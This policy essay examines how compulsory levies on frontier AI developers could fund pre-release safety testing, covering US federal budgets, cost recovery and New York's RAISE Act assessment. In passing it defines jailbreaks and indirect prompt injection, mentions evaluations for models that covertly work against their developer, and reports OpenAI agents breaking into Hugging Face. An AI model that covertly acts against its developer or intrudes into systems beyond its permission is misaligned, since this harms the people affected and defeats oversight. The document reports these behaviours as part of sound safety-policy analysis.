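# Levies on AI developers to fund safety evaluations of frontier models before release

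## Who pays for testing frontier AI models now

Taxpayers, donors and the developers themselves currently pay for testing frontier AI models, on terms that any of them can change. A levy would be a compulsory charge on the companies that build the most capable models, used to fund tests of those models before public release. Governments charge banks, drug makers and chemical companies in a similar way for overseeing them, but no known law levies AI developers specifically for testing before release. New York's RAISE Act comes closest, since from 1 January 2027 it charges large developers for the cost of administering a transparency law.

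Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability, and laws usually define them by the computing power used to train them. A pre-deployment evaluation tests such a model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before its release. To measure capability, evaluators test whether the model can, for instance, break into a computer network or help someone make a chemical weapon. They prefer to use a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, because a model may refuse tasks it is able to do. To test the safeguards, they restore them and attack them. One attack is the jailbreak, a prompt written to make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Another is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the model will read.

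Agents, models that carry out long tasks without supervision, take even more work to test. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, gave the example of booking a flight. Older methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right one, but it could have made a huge mistake along the way. Someone has to review every step, and that work has to be paid for.

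Most testing of frontier models begins inside the company that built them, at its own expense. When Gray Swan (2026), a Pittsburgh company that tests models for developers and governments, launched a public tracker of model risks, it noted that much of the data from this testing stays private. Once someone outside the company does the testing, there is a question of who else should pay.

### Public budgets

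In the United States, that outsider is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and gave it its current name in 2026.

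On 5 May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let government evaluators examine models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Developers often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. NIST said the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, which MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* dates to August 2024, and the center renegotiated both to fit the new administration's priorities.

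All five agreements are voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier lab now takes part, though it did not count Meta. It also noted that the center has no permanent legal standing and that, as of May, Congress had passed none of the bills drafted to provide it. NIST mentioned no payment by the developers. The center receives $10 million a year in federal funding, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press's figures.

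The day before the May announcement, the press reported that the White House was considering a mandatory review of models before release. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June was milder, calling for a framework to test the hacking abilities of frontier models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that participation was still voluntary when officials finished the framework in the summer. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross a classified threshold. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before the first trusted partners receive them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The White House had still not published the framework when CBS News looked into it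 in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders cannot easily judge how demanding the tests are.

The arrangement has changed since October, but testing has not become compulsory. On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials of the center would move to the White House. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. By then the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Some observers think being closer to the president could bring the center more money. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has asked policymakers to increase the center's funding.

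When testing depends on a public budget, whoever controls the appropriation can shrink the testing, redirect it or withhold its results, and the companies whose products make it necessary contribute nothing beyond their ordinary taxes. A larger budget solves only part of this problem. Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government created after the 2023 AI safety summit, has a far larger public budget and its own arrangements with developers, including one with Microsoft, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Yet the Trump administration at one point asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the institute. The Straits Times, citing the Telegraph, reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) that the administration has since dropped the request.

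### Donations, contracts and access

Donors pay for some of the testing that governments do not do. METR, a nonprofit evaluator in California, has been funded largely by donations. It has declined payment from developers for its evaluations but has accepted free access to models and computing credits, which let it run models without being billed. Donations allow an evaluator to work without being paid by the developers whose models it tests. But the money comes from a handful of donors who can change their priorities in any year, and their giving does not automatically increase when developers release more models.

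Developers can also hire evaluators themselves. This will become more common because the companies that signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House in September 2026, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. According to TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian news report on the accord's timetable, the companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for their internal safety controls, so they may hire auditors a month before those standards are in place.

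A contract lets the developer buy the testing it wants, quickly and at the scale it needs, but it also makes the evaluator dependent on the company being tested. That company can limit the evaluator's access or stop using its services, as the Associated Press observed of OpenAI and Anthropic. Gray Swan, which sells evaluations, evidently expects its readers to care who paid for them. It distinguishes the private evaluations it conducts for AI labs from its public ones, which it says it funds itself and publishes with full editorial control over the findings. This description comes from a press release and warrants some skepticism, and Gray Swan developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, another signatory of the accord.

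Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, would avoid evaluators' dependence on developers by using federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. Their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they do not rely on developers' money, and they already have secure facilities and government contracts. Ordinary public funding, like a levy, can keep evaluators from depending on developers for pay, provided that the funding continues.

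Developers also contribute in kind. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators receive model checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in its training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and time with the engineers, depending on the evaluation. Apollo will use such material to look for signs that a model could covertly work against its developer, and to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will study alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

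Evaluators cannot buy this material on the open market. The developer decides what to share and for how long, and access does not pay an evaluator's salaries. A levy could pay them, but evaluators might still have nothing to test unless the law also required developers to provide access to their models.

### What makes a charge a levy

Laws are beginning to give governments a role in checking AI companies' claims, and that work needs funding. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and empowers public bodies to verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law, concludes that California still has to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. A levy is one way to pay for such work. Levies are easily confused with other charges, partly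 because American statutes often call them "fees" or "assessments".

Suppose a public testing programme costs $50 million a year. A government could fund it from a general tax, such as the tax on company profits. Bakeries and airlines would contribute along with AI developers, the revenue would go into the common treasury, and the testers would compete for it with all other public spending. A levy, by contrast, is charged to a defined group, here the developers of frontier models, to pay for a stated activity. The cost of that activity also limits the total. If testing costs $50 million, the authority should not collect $80 million, and the more the revenue exceeds the cost, the more the levy resembles a tax.

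The programme could instead charge each developer for testing its own model. A developer could decline the test if it found the price too high or feared the result. A levy is compulsory and may be due even in a year when the developer releases nothing. A fine is also compulsory, but it punishes a breach of the law and would raise no money if every company complied. Companies owe a levy because they belong to the group it covers, even if they have done nothing wrong. A levy law will usually include fines for companies that do not pay.

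An authority runs a levy in four steps. First, it works out the cost base, the total expense that the levy is meant to recover. Second, it lists the payers, either by self-identification, in which companies declare that they belong to the group, or by designation, in which the authority lists them without waiting for them to declare. Third, it divides the cost base among them by a formula. The simplest formula is equal shares; others use an allocation base, a quantity such as revenue or training compute that differs between companies. Fourth, it collects the money. If the first bills were based on estimates, a true-up at the end of the period replaces the estimates with actual costs.

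If five developers are on the levy list and split the cost of a $50 million programme equally, each owes $10 million. If one never comes forward, the authority can raise the other four bills to $12.5 million, cut the testing, or ask the treasury for the missing $10 million. Raising the bills makes honest companies pay for another company's evasion, which gives each of them a reason to care who is on the list.

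### Free-riding

The economic case for a compulsory levy is that developers can otherwise free-ride, benefiting from testing that others pay for. For example, five developers might share a test suite that costs $10 million to build and run. Any of them could afford it. Each would gain $4 million from having it, because its staff would no longer build the same tests separately and because a disaster at one company can lead to public anger and hurried legislation against all five. Together they would gain $20 million from a $10 million investment. But a developer that paid for the suite alone would lose $6 million while its four competitors gained $4 million each, so each developer waits for another to pay.

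The five companies could form a voluntary club. If all five pay, each contributes $2 million and gains $2 million after its contribution. A company that leaves does better, since it gets the full $4 million benefit without paying, while the other four pay $2.5 million each. If a second company leaves, the remaining three pay about $3.3 million each and still gain slightly. A third would not leave, because the last two would lose money paying $5 million each and the suite would go unbuilt. Voluntary funding can therefore survive in this example, with three companies paying for all five. But each company would rather be one of the two that don't pay, and the suite may never get built while they argue about who pays. An equal levy settles the argument by charging each company $2 million.

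The numbers are invented, and the example makes two assumptions. The first is that the developers share the benefit of testing. That is plausible for test methods, secure facilities and trained staff, but less so for a test run on one company's model, which mostly informs that company and the people exposed to its product. The second is that the developers are the right people to count. If a test keeps a dangerous model off the market, most of the benefit goes to people who have never dealt with any of the five companies, and one can argue that the public should pay for its own protection through general taxes. The usual reply is that the developers create the risk and earn the revenue from it, so they should pay for the checks, just as the price of a car should include the cost of crash tests. Free-riding alone does not settle that disagreement, because it shows only that voluntary payments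 are likely to fall short of what the testing is worth, and a tax would fix the shortfall as well as a levy would.

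## What evaluations cost and which costs a levy can recover

A levy authority must work out its costs before it can bill developers. For the United States, a good starting point is a 2026 report on the federal testing center's funding by Jonah Weinbaum and Arthur Tellis of IFP, a Washington think tank. They estimated that all the work the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives the center would cost $84 million a year, or $26 million for a minimal version. They spoke to evaluation organisations and compared staffing with bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The figures are projections made in May 2026 as part of a case for more funding, and they cover a good deal of work besides testing.

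### What the money buys

Most of the money pays for staff. IFP allows about $350,000 a year for each technical post, which is a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone at NIST. That may still be too little for senior researchers. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a House hearing in the summer of 2026 that people with these skills could easily earn more at private companies, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

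Of the estimate, $24.6 million is for developing evaluations and standards (about 70 posts) and $13.7 million is for running the evaluations and monitoring the field (about 39 posts). IFP expects the development work to shrink, because a finished test suite can run for many years before it needs major updates. That seems optimistic for frontier models, because a test measures very little once every model passes it, and it may become useless sooner if its questions leak into training data.

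Running a test also takes a lot of labour. A model's performance depends on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and instructions, so evaluators have to try several versions of it to find out what the model can do. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check, for example, whether it failed because a question was flawed.

IFP sets computing power at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or a little under $6 million of the $84 million. This is probably its least reliable number. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) reported that running benchmarks on frontier models was becoming more expensive, and an agent that works for hours uses far more computing power than a model that answers one question. Costs would also rise, without any extra testing, if an evaluator had to pay the market price for the access and credits that developers give METR for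 free.

Some evaluations need human comparison groups. To find out whether a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work, evaluators have to know how far novices get without it. They recruit two groups, set them the same harmless stand-in tasks and give only one group the model. If each group had 50 people working 40 hours at $50 an hour, it would cost $100,000 in wages, excluding the laboratory and supervisors. Evaluators can reuse the results of the group without the model, as long as the tasks and the other tools available to participants stay the same. Testing five models would then take six groups and $600,000 in wages, instead of ten groups and $1 million.

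Secure facilities are expensive to set up. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed an enlarged center with its own high-security computing facilities. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to establish and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. If an authority spent $200 million on set-up and immediately billed five developers equally, each would owe $40 million, and a sixth that joined a year later would pay nothing toward that cost. Spreading the cost over ten years would add $20 million a year to the total levy, and newcomers would pay a share. But someone, most likely the treasury, would have to advance the money.

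### Shared costs and costs that one model causes

These costs can be sorted by whether they would disappear if a developer cancelled a release. The computing power for that model and the wages of the group using it would disappear, so they are specific to the model. The building, the test suites and the comparison group without the model are shared costs, because they serve every model tested and would still have to be paid for.

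Salaries are harder to classify as shared or model-specific costs. Time sheets can show that 20 people spent March on one company's model, but the authority cannot dismiss them in April just because no company is releasing a model. Forty evaluators at $350,000 each cost $14 million a year whether they test five models or fifteen. An authority that charged only for recorded hours would collect too little in a quiet year to keep its team. It is safer to treat the permanent team as a shared cost and to count only computing power, paid participants and temporary contractors as specific to a model.

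Suppose that shared costs in the $50 million programme described earlier are $40 million and each of five models adds $2 million. The average cost is $10 million a model, but a sixth model would add only $2 million. An authority that used the average to budget for the sixth model would ask for five times what it needed.

Averages based on actual spending are just as unhelpful. The federal center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. It received $10 million in each of the three fiscal years to 2026, plus a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, for a crude average of roughly $1 million per evaluation. But that money also paid for research and standards, and the evaluations vary widely. NIST (2026) lists automated tests of mathematics and software engineering alongside assessments of chemical and biological capabilities that involve several agencies. A levy authority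 would need the cost of each kind of evaluation, including the computing power and staff time that developers contribute. Neither an annual appropriation nor IFP's breakdown by activity provides those figures.

### What governments spend now

Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, including $10 million for the center, as members of Congress noted in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending, quotes the statement accompanying the budget as providing "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work but "up to" $10 million for the center, so the center's $10 million was a maximum. IFP puts the center's budget at $15 million by adding half of the loan.

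The president's fiscal 2027 request would raise the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to budget slides from NIST (2026), though IFP gives the new total as $27 million. Congress had not decided on the funding by mid-November. The government was running on a stopgap funding law that expires on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Such laws generally keep agencies near the previous year's spending.

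Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to give the center a permanent legal basis would provide $20 million a year. He told the same hearing that the center probably needed closer to $100 million. He had offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because, FedScoop reported, nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) also asks for at least $100 million, to support compulsory vetting. Much of the gap between these figures comes from the different jobs each proposal would give the center.

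Britain's institute already works on a larger scale. The Associated Press put its funding at about eight times the center's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put it at almost six times, with more than three times the staff. If both estimates used the center's $10 million appropriation as the baseline, the institute receives roughly $60 million to $80 million a year. Its accounts in pounds would be a more reliable basis for comparison. Transformer also found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none from the American center. The larger budget may explain the difference, but so could better working relations with developers.

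IFP calculated that the United States would spend $850 million a year on the center if it gave it the same share of the government budget that Britain gives its institute. That figure is a poor guide to the costs a levy would need to cover, because testing a given model costs no more in a large country than in a small one.

### Full or partial recovery

A levy for testing should recover only part of IFP's $84 million. Developing and running evaluations account for $38.3 million, and a proportional share of support staff, overheads, contracts and computing power brings that to about $62 million. The other $22 million or so would pay for work such as recruiting experts to advise policymakers and representing the country in international standards bodies.

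Even $62 million is too high, because it includes research on how other countries use AI and tests of foreign models. NIST lists rapid evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, among the center's tasks. American developers could reasonably object to paying for tests of competitors that the authority may have no way to bill. General taxes would be a better way to fund that work. When another federal agency wants a model tested for its own use, that agency can pay. The draft spending bill that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) prepared in November would similarly require the Commerce Department to charge other agencies for managing radio spectrum.

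Once the authority has defined the cost base, the law can require full recovery, in which developers pay all of it, or partial recovery, in which the treasury pays a set share. Partial recovery makes sense if the public gains much of the benefit. It also gives the treasury a reason to question the evaluator's spending. But the treasury's share depends on an annual vote. If a levy recovers 60% of a $50 million programme, developers pay $30 million and the treasury owes $20 million. If Congress provides only $5 million, the programme shrinks to $35 million and developers pay 86% of it. Full recovery avoids this problem but makes the evaluator dependent on a charge that the companies will want to reduce.

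### When several models arrive at once

Legislators also have to choose between fixing the budget in advance and billing developers for actual costs. With a fixed budget, developers know what they will owe, but the budget can fail even when the annual total is generous.

Suppose the budget pays for 40 evaluators, and a full evaluation occupies 20 of them for a month. They can test two models a month, or 24 a year, which is more than the ten the authority expects. But if four developers each finish a model in the same month, the evaluations need 80 person-months of work and the team can supply only 40. The authority must either give each model half an evaluation or test two and make the others wait. It could not have used idle months earlier in the year to test these models, because they did not exist yet. At IFP's staff costs, the missing 40 person-months would cost only about $1.2 million,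 but a fixed budget without a reserve could not cover them. The authority may also struggle to find qualified people with security clearances who are free for a single month.

A legal deadline makes the shortage more serious. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, analysed OpenAI's proposal for a federal law that would require the center to evaluate models before release but let developers go ahead if it did not finish in time. Khan points out that the law would therefore guarantee only the evaluations the center had the capacity to finish. In the example, two of the four models could be released untested without any developer breaking the law.

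In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also expects the volume of work to be the government's main constraint. Government could keep the necessary expertise but would probably struggle to examine every developer continuously as the number of developers, agents and recognised risks grew. ARI would let accredited private organisations take on some of the work once enough of them existed.

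An authority can cover the cost of a busy year more easily if it bills developers for actual costs, with a true-up to correct for the difference from its estimate. Suppose it expected to evaluate five models at $2 million each, on top of $40 million in shared costs. If eight models arrived, the total would rise from $50 million to $56 million, and five developers paying equally would each owe another $1.2 million. If only three arrived, each developer would get $800,000 back.

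The true-up comes at the end of the year, but the evaluators need the money in the busy month. A levy therefore needs a reserve or permission to borrow, and preferably standing contracts with outside evaluators. IFP suggests that the center could pay for surges from the Commerce Department's Non-Recurring Expenses Fund, which typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year. A levy could repay the advance through the true-up.

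### Charging for repeated tests

A developer whose model does badly in an evaluation may fix it and submit it again. If the second test costs another $2 million and all five developers share the bill, the other four pay $400,000 each for a problem they did not cause. Sharing the bill also gives developers less reason to test their models properly before submitting them, since the public evaluators will find the faults.

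Charging that developer the full $2 million solves both problems, but it could discourage a company from volunteering for a second test after a late change to its model. It would also burden newcomers most. Khan warns that evaluation requirements could act as a tollbooth when a startup first reaches the frontier, depending on where the threshold is set and who pays.

The best reason to charge a developer is extra work it caused, such as testing a substantially changed model or restarting after the company supplied the wrong version. A charge for failing would give companies another reason to dispute results, and an evaluator that kept the money would gain by failing more models. The authority should therefore use the proceeds to reduce the next general levy. The cost of repeating an evaluation because the test was faulty should go into the shared costs.

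### Keeping the evaluator's costs down

Companies that pay a levy will object that an evaluator with guaranteed funding has little reason to economise. Under full recovery with a true-up, it can hire too many people or buy more computing power than it needs and charge developers, who cannot switch to another evaluator. The objection is fair, but the American center's flat $10 million in funding suggests that underfunding is currently the more pressing problem.

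A cap is the most direct way to limit costs, and American chemical law has one for its fees. But a cap can reduce useful work as well as waste, because an evaluator that reaches its limit can save money by running fewer tests, and outsiders may not notice. If computing costs keep rising, a fixed cap will also pay for less testing each year, so the law needs a way to adjust it.

Published accounts would show whether the savings came from better methods or less thorough evaluations, if they reported staff time, computing power and the number and kind of tests. Some details would have to stay secret, particularly for classified work, but total costs by type of evaluation should reveal little about any model. Developers would have a strong interest in reading these accounts, but also in cheap, undemanding tests, so an independent auditor should examine the accounts too. ARI proposes that the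 regulator investigate why when two examiners reach markedly different conclusions about a developer, which would help check the quality of evaluations.

The law could also make the levy expire unless legislators renew it. ARI's whole regulatory scheme would end after nine years without a new vote, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would review each part before then. Nine years is a long time to leave a levy unchanged when testing methods and computing costs change quickly. A shorter period would expose waste sooner, but developers could lobby more often to end the levy, and it would be harder to recruit staff for permanent posts. Keeping the levy for longer but reviewing the amount every two or three years would avoid much of the uncertainty about its future.

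## New York's assessment on large frontier developers

From 1 January 2027, New York will charge large frontier developers the full cost of administering its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, with no cap on the total. The Act requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not provide for state testing of models before release. A levy to fund such testing would still face many of the same problems as this assessment.

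The legislature passed the first version of the Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed the replacement, Senate Bill 8828, on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The replacement is more specific about which companies the Act covers but vague about how to divide the assessment among them.

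Section 1428 contains the rules on payment. The enacted text, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), has the same wording as the bill the New York State Senate (2026) published in January.

### Registering with the state

Section 1428 bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, even in part, without filing a current disclosure statement and "paying the required share". The Act counts a company as a large frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and its revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that coverage depends on the model's connection to New York, not the location of the company's headquarters, and a company that offers its chatbot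 to New Yorkers will find it hard to deny such a connection.

Deploying a model means making it available to third parties, but the Act excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation. A developer could give an evaluator in Manhattan access to an unreleased model without deploying it. The developer would still have to register if it trained the model in New York, since the ban covers development too. The Act exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges. It also exempts the Empire AI consortium, through which the state and private partners provide computing power for research.

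Developers file the statement with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new part of the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement mostly identifies the company, listing the names under which it does business, its main address, its New York offices and three contacts for officials. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer has to list only owners of 50% or more, and many publicly traded companies have no such owner.

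These lists could help officials identify a developer's affiliates, whose revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold. But the Act does not require developers to report their revenue, training compute or number of models, and the department will probably need at least one of these figures to divide the assessment among developers. DIGIT can request them, because the Act lets it decide what else the statement must contain.

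Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or the reported information changes materially. A company's status can change within that period. A company with revenue of $480 million in 2026 and $700 million in 2027 would owe nothing in 2027 and become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. If a developer's revenue fell below the threshold, it would drop out and the others would have to cover its share. The Act sets no separate payment schedule, so developers cannot tell from the two-year cycle how often they will be billed.

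### Dividing the bill

The Act sets out the charge in one sentence, which requires the Department of Financial Services to assess large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the operating expenses of administering the Act, including "all direct and indirect costs". The Act also uses "assessment" in an unrelated sense, for a developer's own study of catastrophic risk, which the developer must summarise for DIGIT, normally every three months.

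"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the Act does not specify in proportion to what. Suppose administering it costs $3 million a year and three developers have revenues of $1 billion, $29 billion and $70 billion. If they pay in proportion to revenue, they owe $30,000, $870,000 and $2.1 million. If they pay equally, each owes $1 million, which is about 33 times as much for the smallest developer. That developer could object that equal shares are not pro rata, since the term normally implies a quantity that differs between payers.

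Revenue is the most likely base for the assessment, because the department already needs to know it to decide who is a large frontier developer. But the Act uses revenue only for that purpose, and the department could instead choose training compute, the number of models or sales in New York. If it chose revenue, it would have to decide whether to count a group's whole revenue or only its AI revenue, which would make a large difference to a company like Google.

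The same sentence sets no due date and has no provision for estimates, refunds or disputes over a developer's share. DIGIT can fill these gaps using its broad rulemaking power under the Act. Without such rules, a developer must still be paying "the required share", a term the Act does not define, to operate lawfully in the state from 1 January. The sensible reading is that nothing is due until the department sends a bill.

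### How the department bills virtual-currency firms

The department, which also supervises banks and insurers, could borrow from Part 102, its rule for billing virtual-currency firms. CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* describes an annual charge with two components. The regulatory component covers the baseline cost of examining a firm. The supervisory component depends on the firm's size, which the department measures in two ways. One is the dollar value of the virtual currency the firm holds for customers, averaged over earlier quarter-ends, and the other is the number of its New York transactions in the previous calendar year. The department classes the firm as small, medium or large on each measure and adds the charges for the two classes to the regulatory component.

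A hypothetical example shows why it helps to have two measures. Suppose each firm pays a $100,000 baseline plus, for each measure, $50,000 if it is small, $200,000 if it is medium and $600,000 if it is large. A custodian that stores billions for a few clients is large by holdings but small by transactions, so it owes $750,000. A busy exchange that holds little overnight is small by holdings but large by transactions, so it owes the same. If the department looked only at transactions, the custodian would pay as little as a firm that was small by both measures.

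The drawback of classes is that the charge jumps at their boundaries. A medium firm that grew just enough to become large on one measure would owe another $400,000, while a firm that doubled in size within the large class would pay nothing extra.

For AI developers, the baseline could cover work that each company causes regardless of size, such as processing its disclosure statement and quarterly summaries. The department could divide the remaining costs by revenue and a second measure, perhaps the number of frontier models a company offers in New York. Classes would be particularly useful if the second measure were training compute, which developers tend to keep secret, because a company would have to reveal only its range. But a developer near the bottom of a class could argue that it was not paying a pro rata share if a competitor twice its size received the same bill. The department could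 reduce this risk by using exact proportions for revenue, for which reliable figures exist.

The billing calendar for virtual-currency firms would be easier to copy. These firms receive four estimated quarterly bills for the state's fiscal year, which runs from 1 April to 31 March, and then a final adjustment to correct the estimates. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January, so on the same calendar the first bills could cover only three months.

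A rule would also have to cover companies that join partway through a year. Suppose four developers share a $4 million bill equally and a fifth crosses the revenue threshold on 1 January, with one quarter of the fiscal year left. Dividing the total by five would charge the newcomer $800,000 for three months. It would be fairer to divide the bill by the number of quarters each company was on the list. The original four have 16 quarters between them and the newcomer has one, so the newcomer would pay one-seventeenth of the bill, about $235,000, and the others about $941,000 each. The department could make this correction in the true-up, once it knows who was on the list and for how long.

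### The published list and the penalties

DIGIT must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, without their contact details. Because the list depends on developers identifying themselves, a company that should have filed but didn't will be missing, and the public will have no official way to tell it apart from one that is too small to be covered. The Act also does not require DIGIT to publish who has paid or how much.

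The department may still be able to bill a company that has not filed, because the payment requirement covers all large frontier developers, whether or not they appear on the list. But section 1428 does not set out a procedure for designation, so the department would have to establish for itself that the company met both thresholds. It would then have to estimate the company's share without the figures a filing might have supplied.

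DIGIT can impose two penalties, after notice and a hearing, on a company that does not file, submits false information or fails to pay on time. The first is $1,000 for each day the company fails to file or to correct false information. The second is "an amount equal to the assessments owed". The daily penalty does not apply to late payment, so a developer that files on time but does not pay would face only the second.

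It is unclear whether that second sum is the original bill or an added penalty of the same size. If a developer owes $1 million, DIGIT might recover only that amount, or it might collect a total of $2 million. The clause applies "in addition to any other penalty or liability" under the Act, which favours doubling because the original bill is a liability under the Act. But the clause describes only the daily amount as a civil penalty, which favours the narrower reading. The difference matters because under the narrower reading a developer that refuses to pay would end up owing only what it owed at the start.

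The penalty clause also has a drafting problem. It applies to any person who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act does not define, though it does define frontier models and large frontier developers. Legislators almost certainly meant a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, and a court would probably read it that way, since otherwise the clause would punish nobody. But a company facing a penalty could argue that the state should not fine it under an undefined term.

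Read literally, "any person" who operates such a model might also include a cloud company that runs another developer's model on its servers. That reading is weaker, because the clause penalizes the absence of a filing "as required by this section", and the section requires a filing only from large frontier developers. The clause also refers to models operated "in part" in New York, whereas the ban covers those operated "in whole or in part". The legislature could correct these problems with a short amendment. An obvious place for DIGIT to ask for one would be the annual report it must publish from January 2028, which must include any changes it recommends to the Act.

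New York's attorney general can seek stronger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They apply to certain breaches by large frontier developers, such as failing to publish or transmit a document that the Act requires. The attorney general could argue that a disclosure statement is such a document, but failing to pay the assessment is not one of the breaches. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported that the state may take action against companies that do not register, and that a spokesperson declined to explain how.

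### Setting up DIGIT

The state began implementing the Act before it had dedicated staff. Employees of the Department of Financial Services did the early work with the state's information technology and homeland security agencies, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, became deputy director in September 2026. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) describes him as a technology lawyer who had led compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. The state planned to hire more full-time staff over the following weeks and months.

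The registration portal opened in November, and the department has told large developers to register by 1 January. It has also issued guidance on the quarterly risk summaries, which are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The assessment has received much less attention. WRFA's summary of the state's requirements lists a duty to "pay assessments" without further detail. National Law Review's compliance guide, which is recent enough to cover the AI enforcement unit that the attorney general announced on 17 November, says only that payments "require attention". Neither gives an amount, a formula or a due date. If the department has chosen a formula, it has not made the formula widely known, and developers registering now cannot work out what they will owe.

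The department may have good reasons to wait, since it does not yet know how many companies will register and cannot predict its office's costs well while the office is still hiring. But it could announce the formula before it knows the amounts. Developers could then challenge the formula on its merits, before they know exactly how much each would save under a different one.

The federal government could also disrupt the plan. Spangler notes that a December 2025 executive order by President Trump announced a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. If a court struck down part of the RAISE Act, a severability clause would keep the rest in force. If the quarterly summaries were struck down, for example, the department could still collect the assessment, but the total would have to fall because the department can charge only for administering the remaining duties.

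### What the money pays for

New York mainly requires large frontier developers to provide information. They must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a transparency report that summarizes their risk assessments and the results. They must also report critical safety incidents to DIGIT within 72 hours. DIGIT must run the reporting system, review incident reports, protect the confidential summaries, maintain the list and write its annual report, and the assessment can pay for all of this work.

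Nothing on that list involves testing a model. A developer can publish its transparency report on the day of release, and it does not need DIGIT's approval to release the model. The report must state how far outside evaluators took part, but the Act sets no minimum, so a developer could apparently report that none did. An Illinois law that also takes effect at the start of 2027 will go further by adding independent audits of compliance, according to The Paypers.

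Only large frontier developers pay the assessment, which covers the cost of administering all the obligations in the Act. Other companies and the public will create some of that cost. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less must also report incidents and publish basic transparency reports, and members of the public can send DIGIT reports of suspected incidents. If a startup's model caused a complicated incident, large frontier developers would fund the review. They might reasonably complain, but the sums are likely to be small compared with their revenue, and a charge for each report would give startups a reason not to report incidents.

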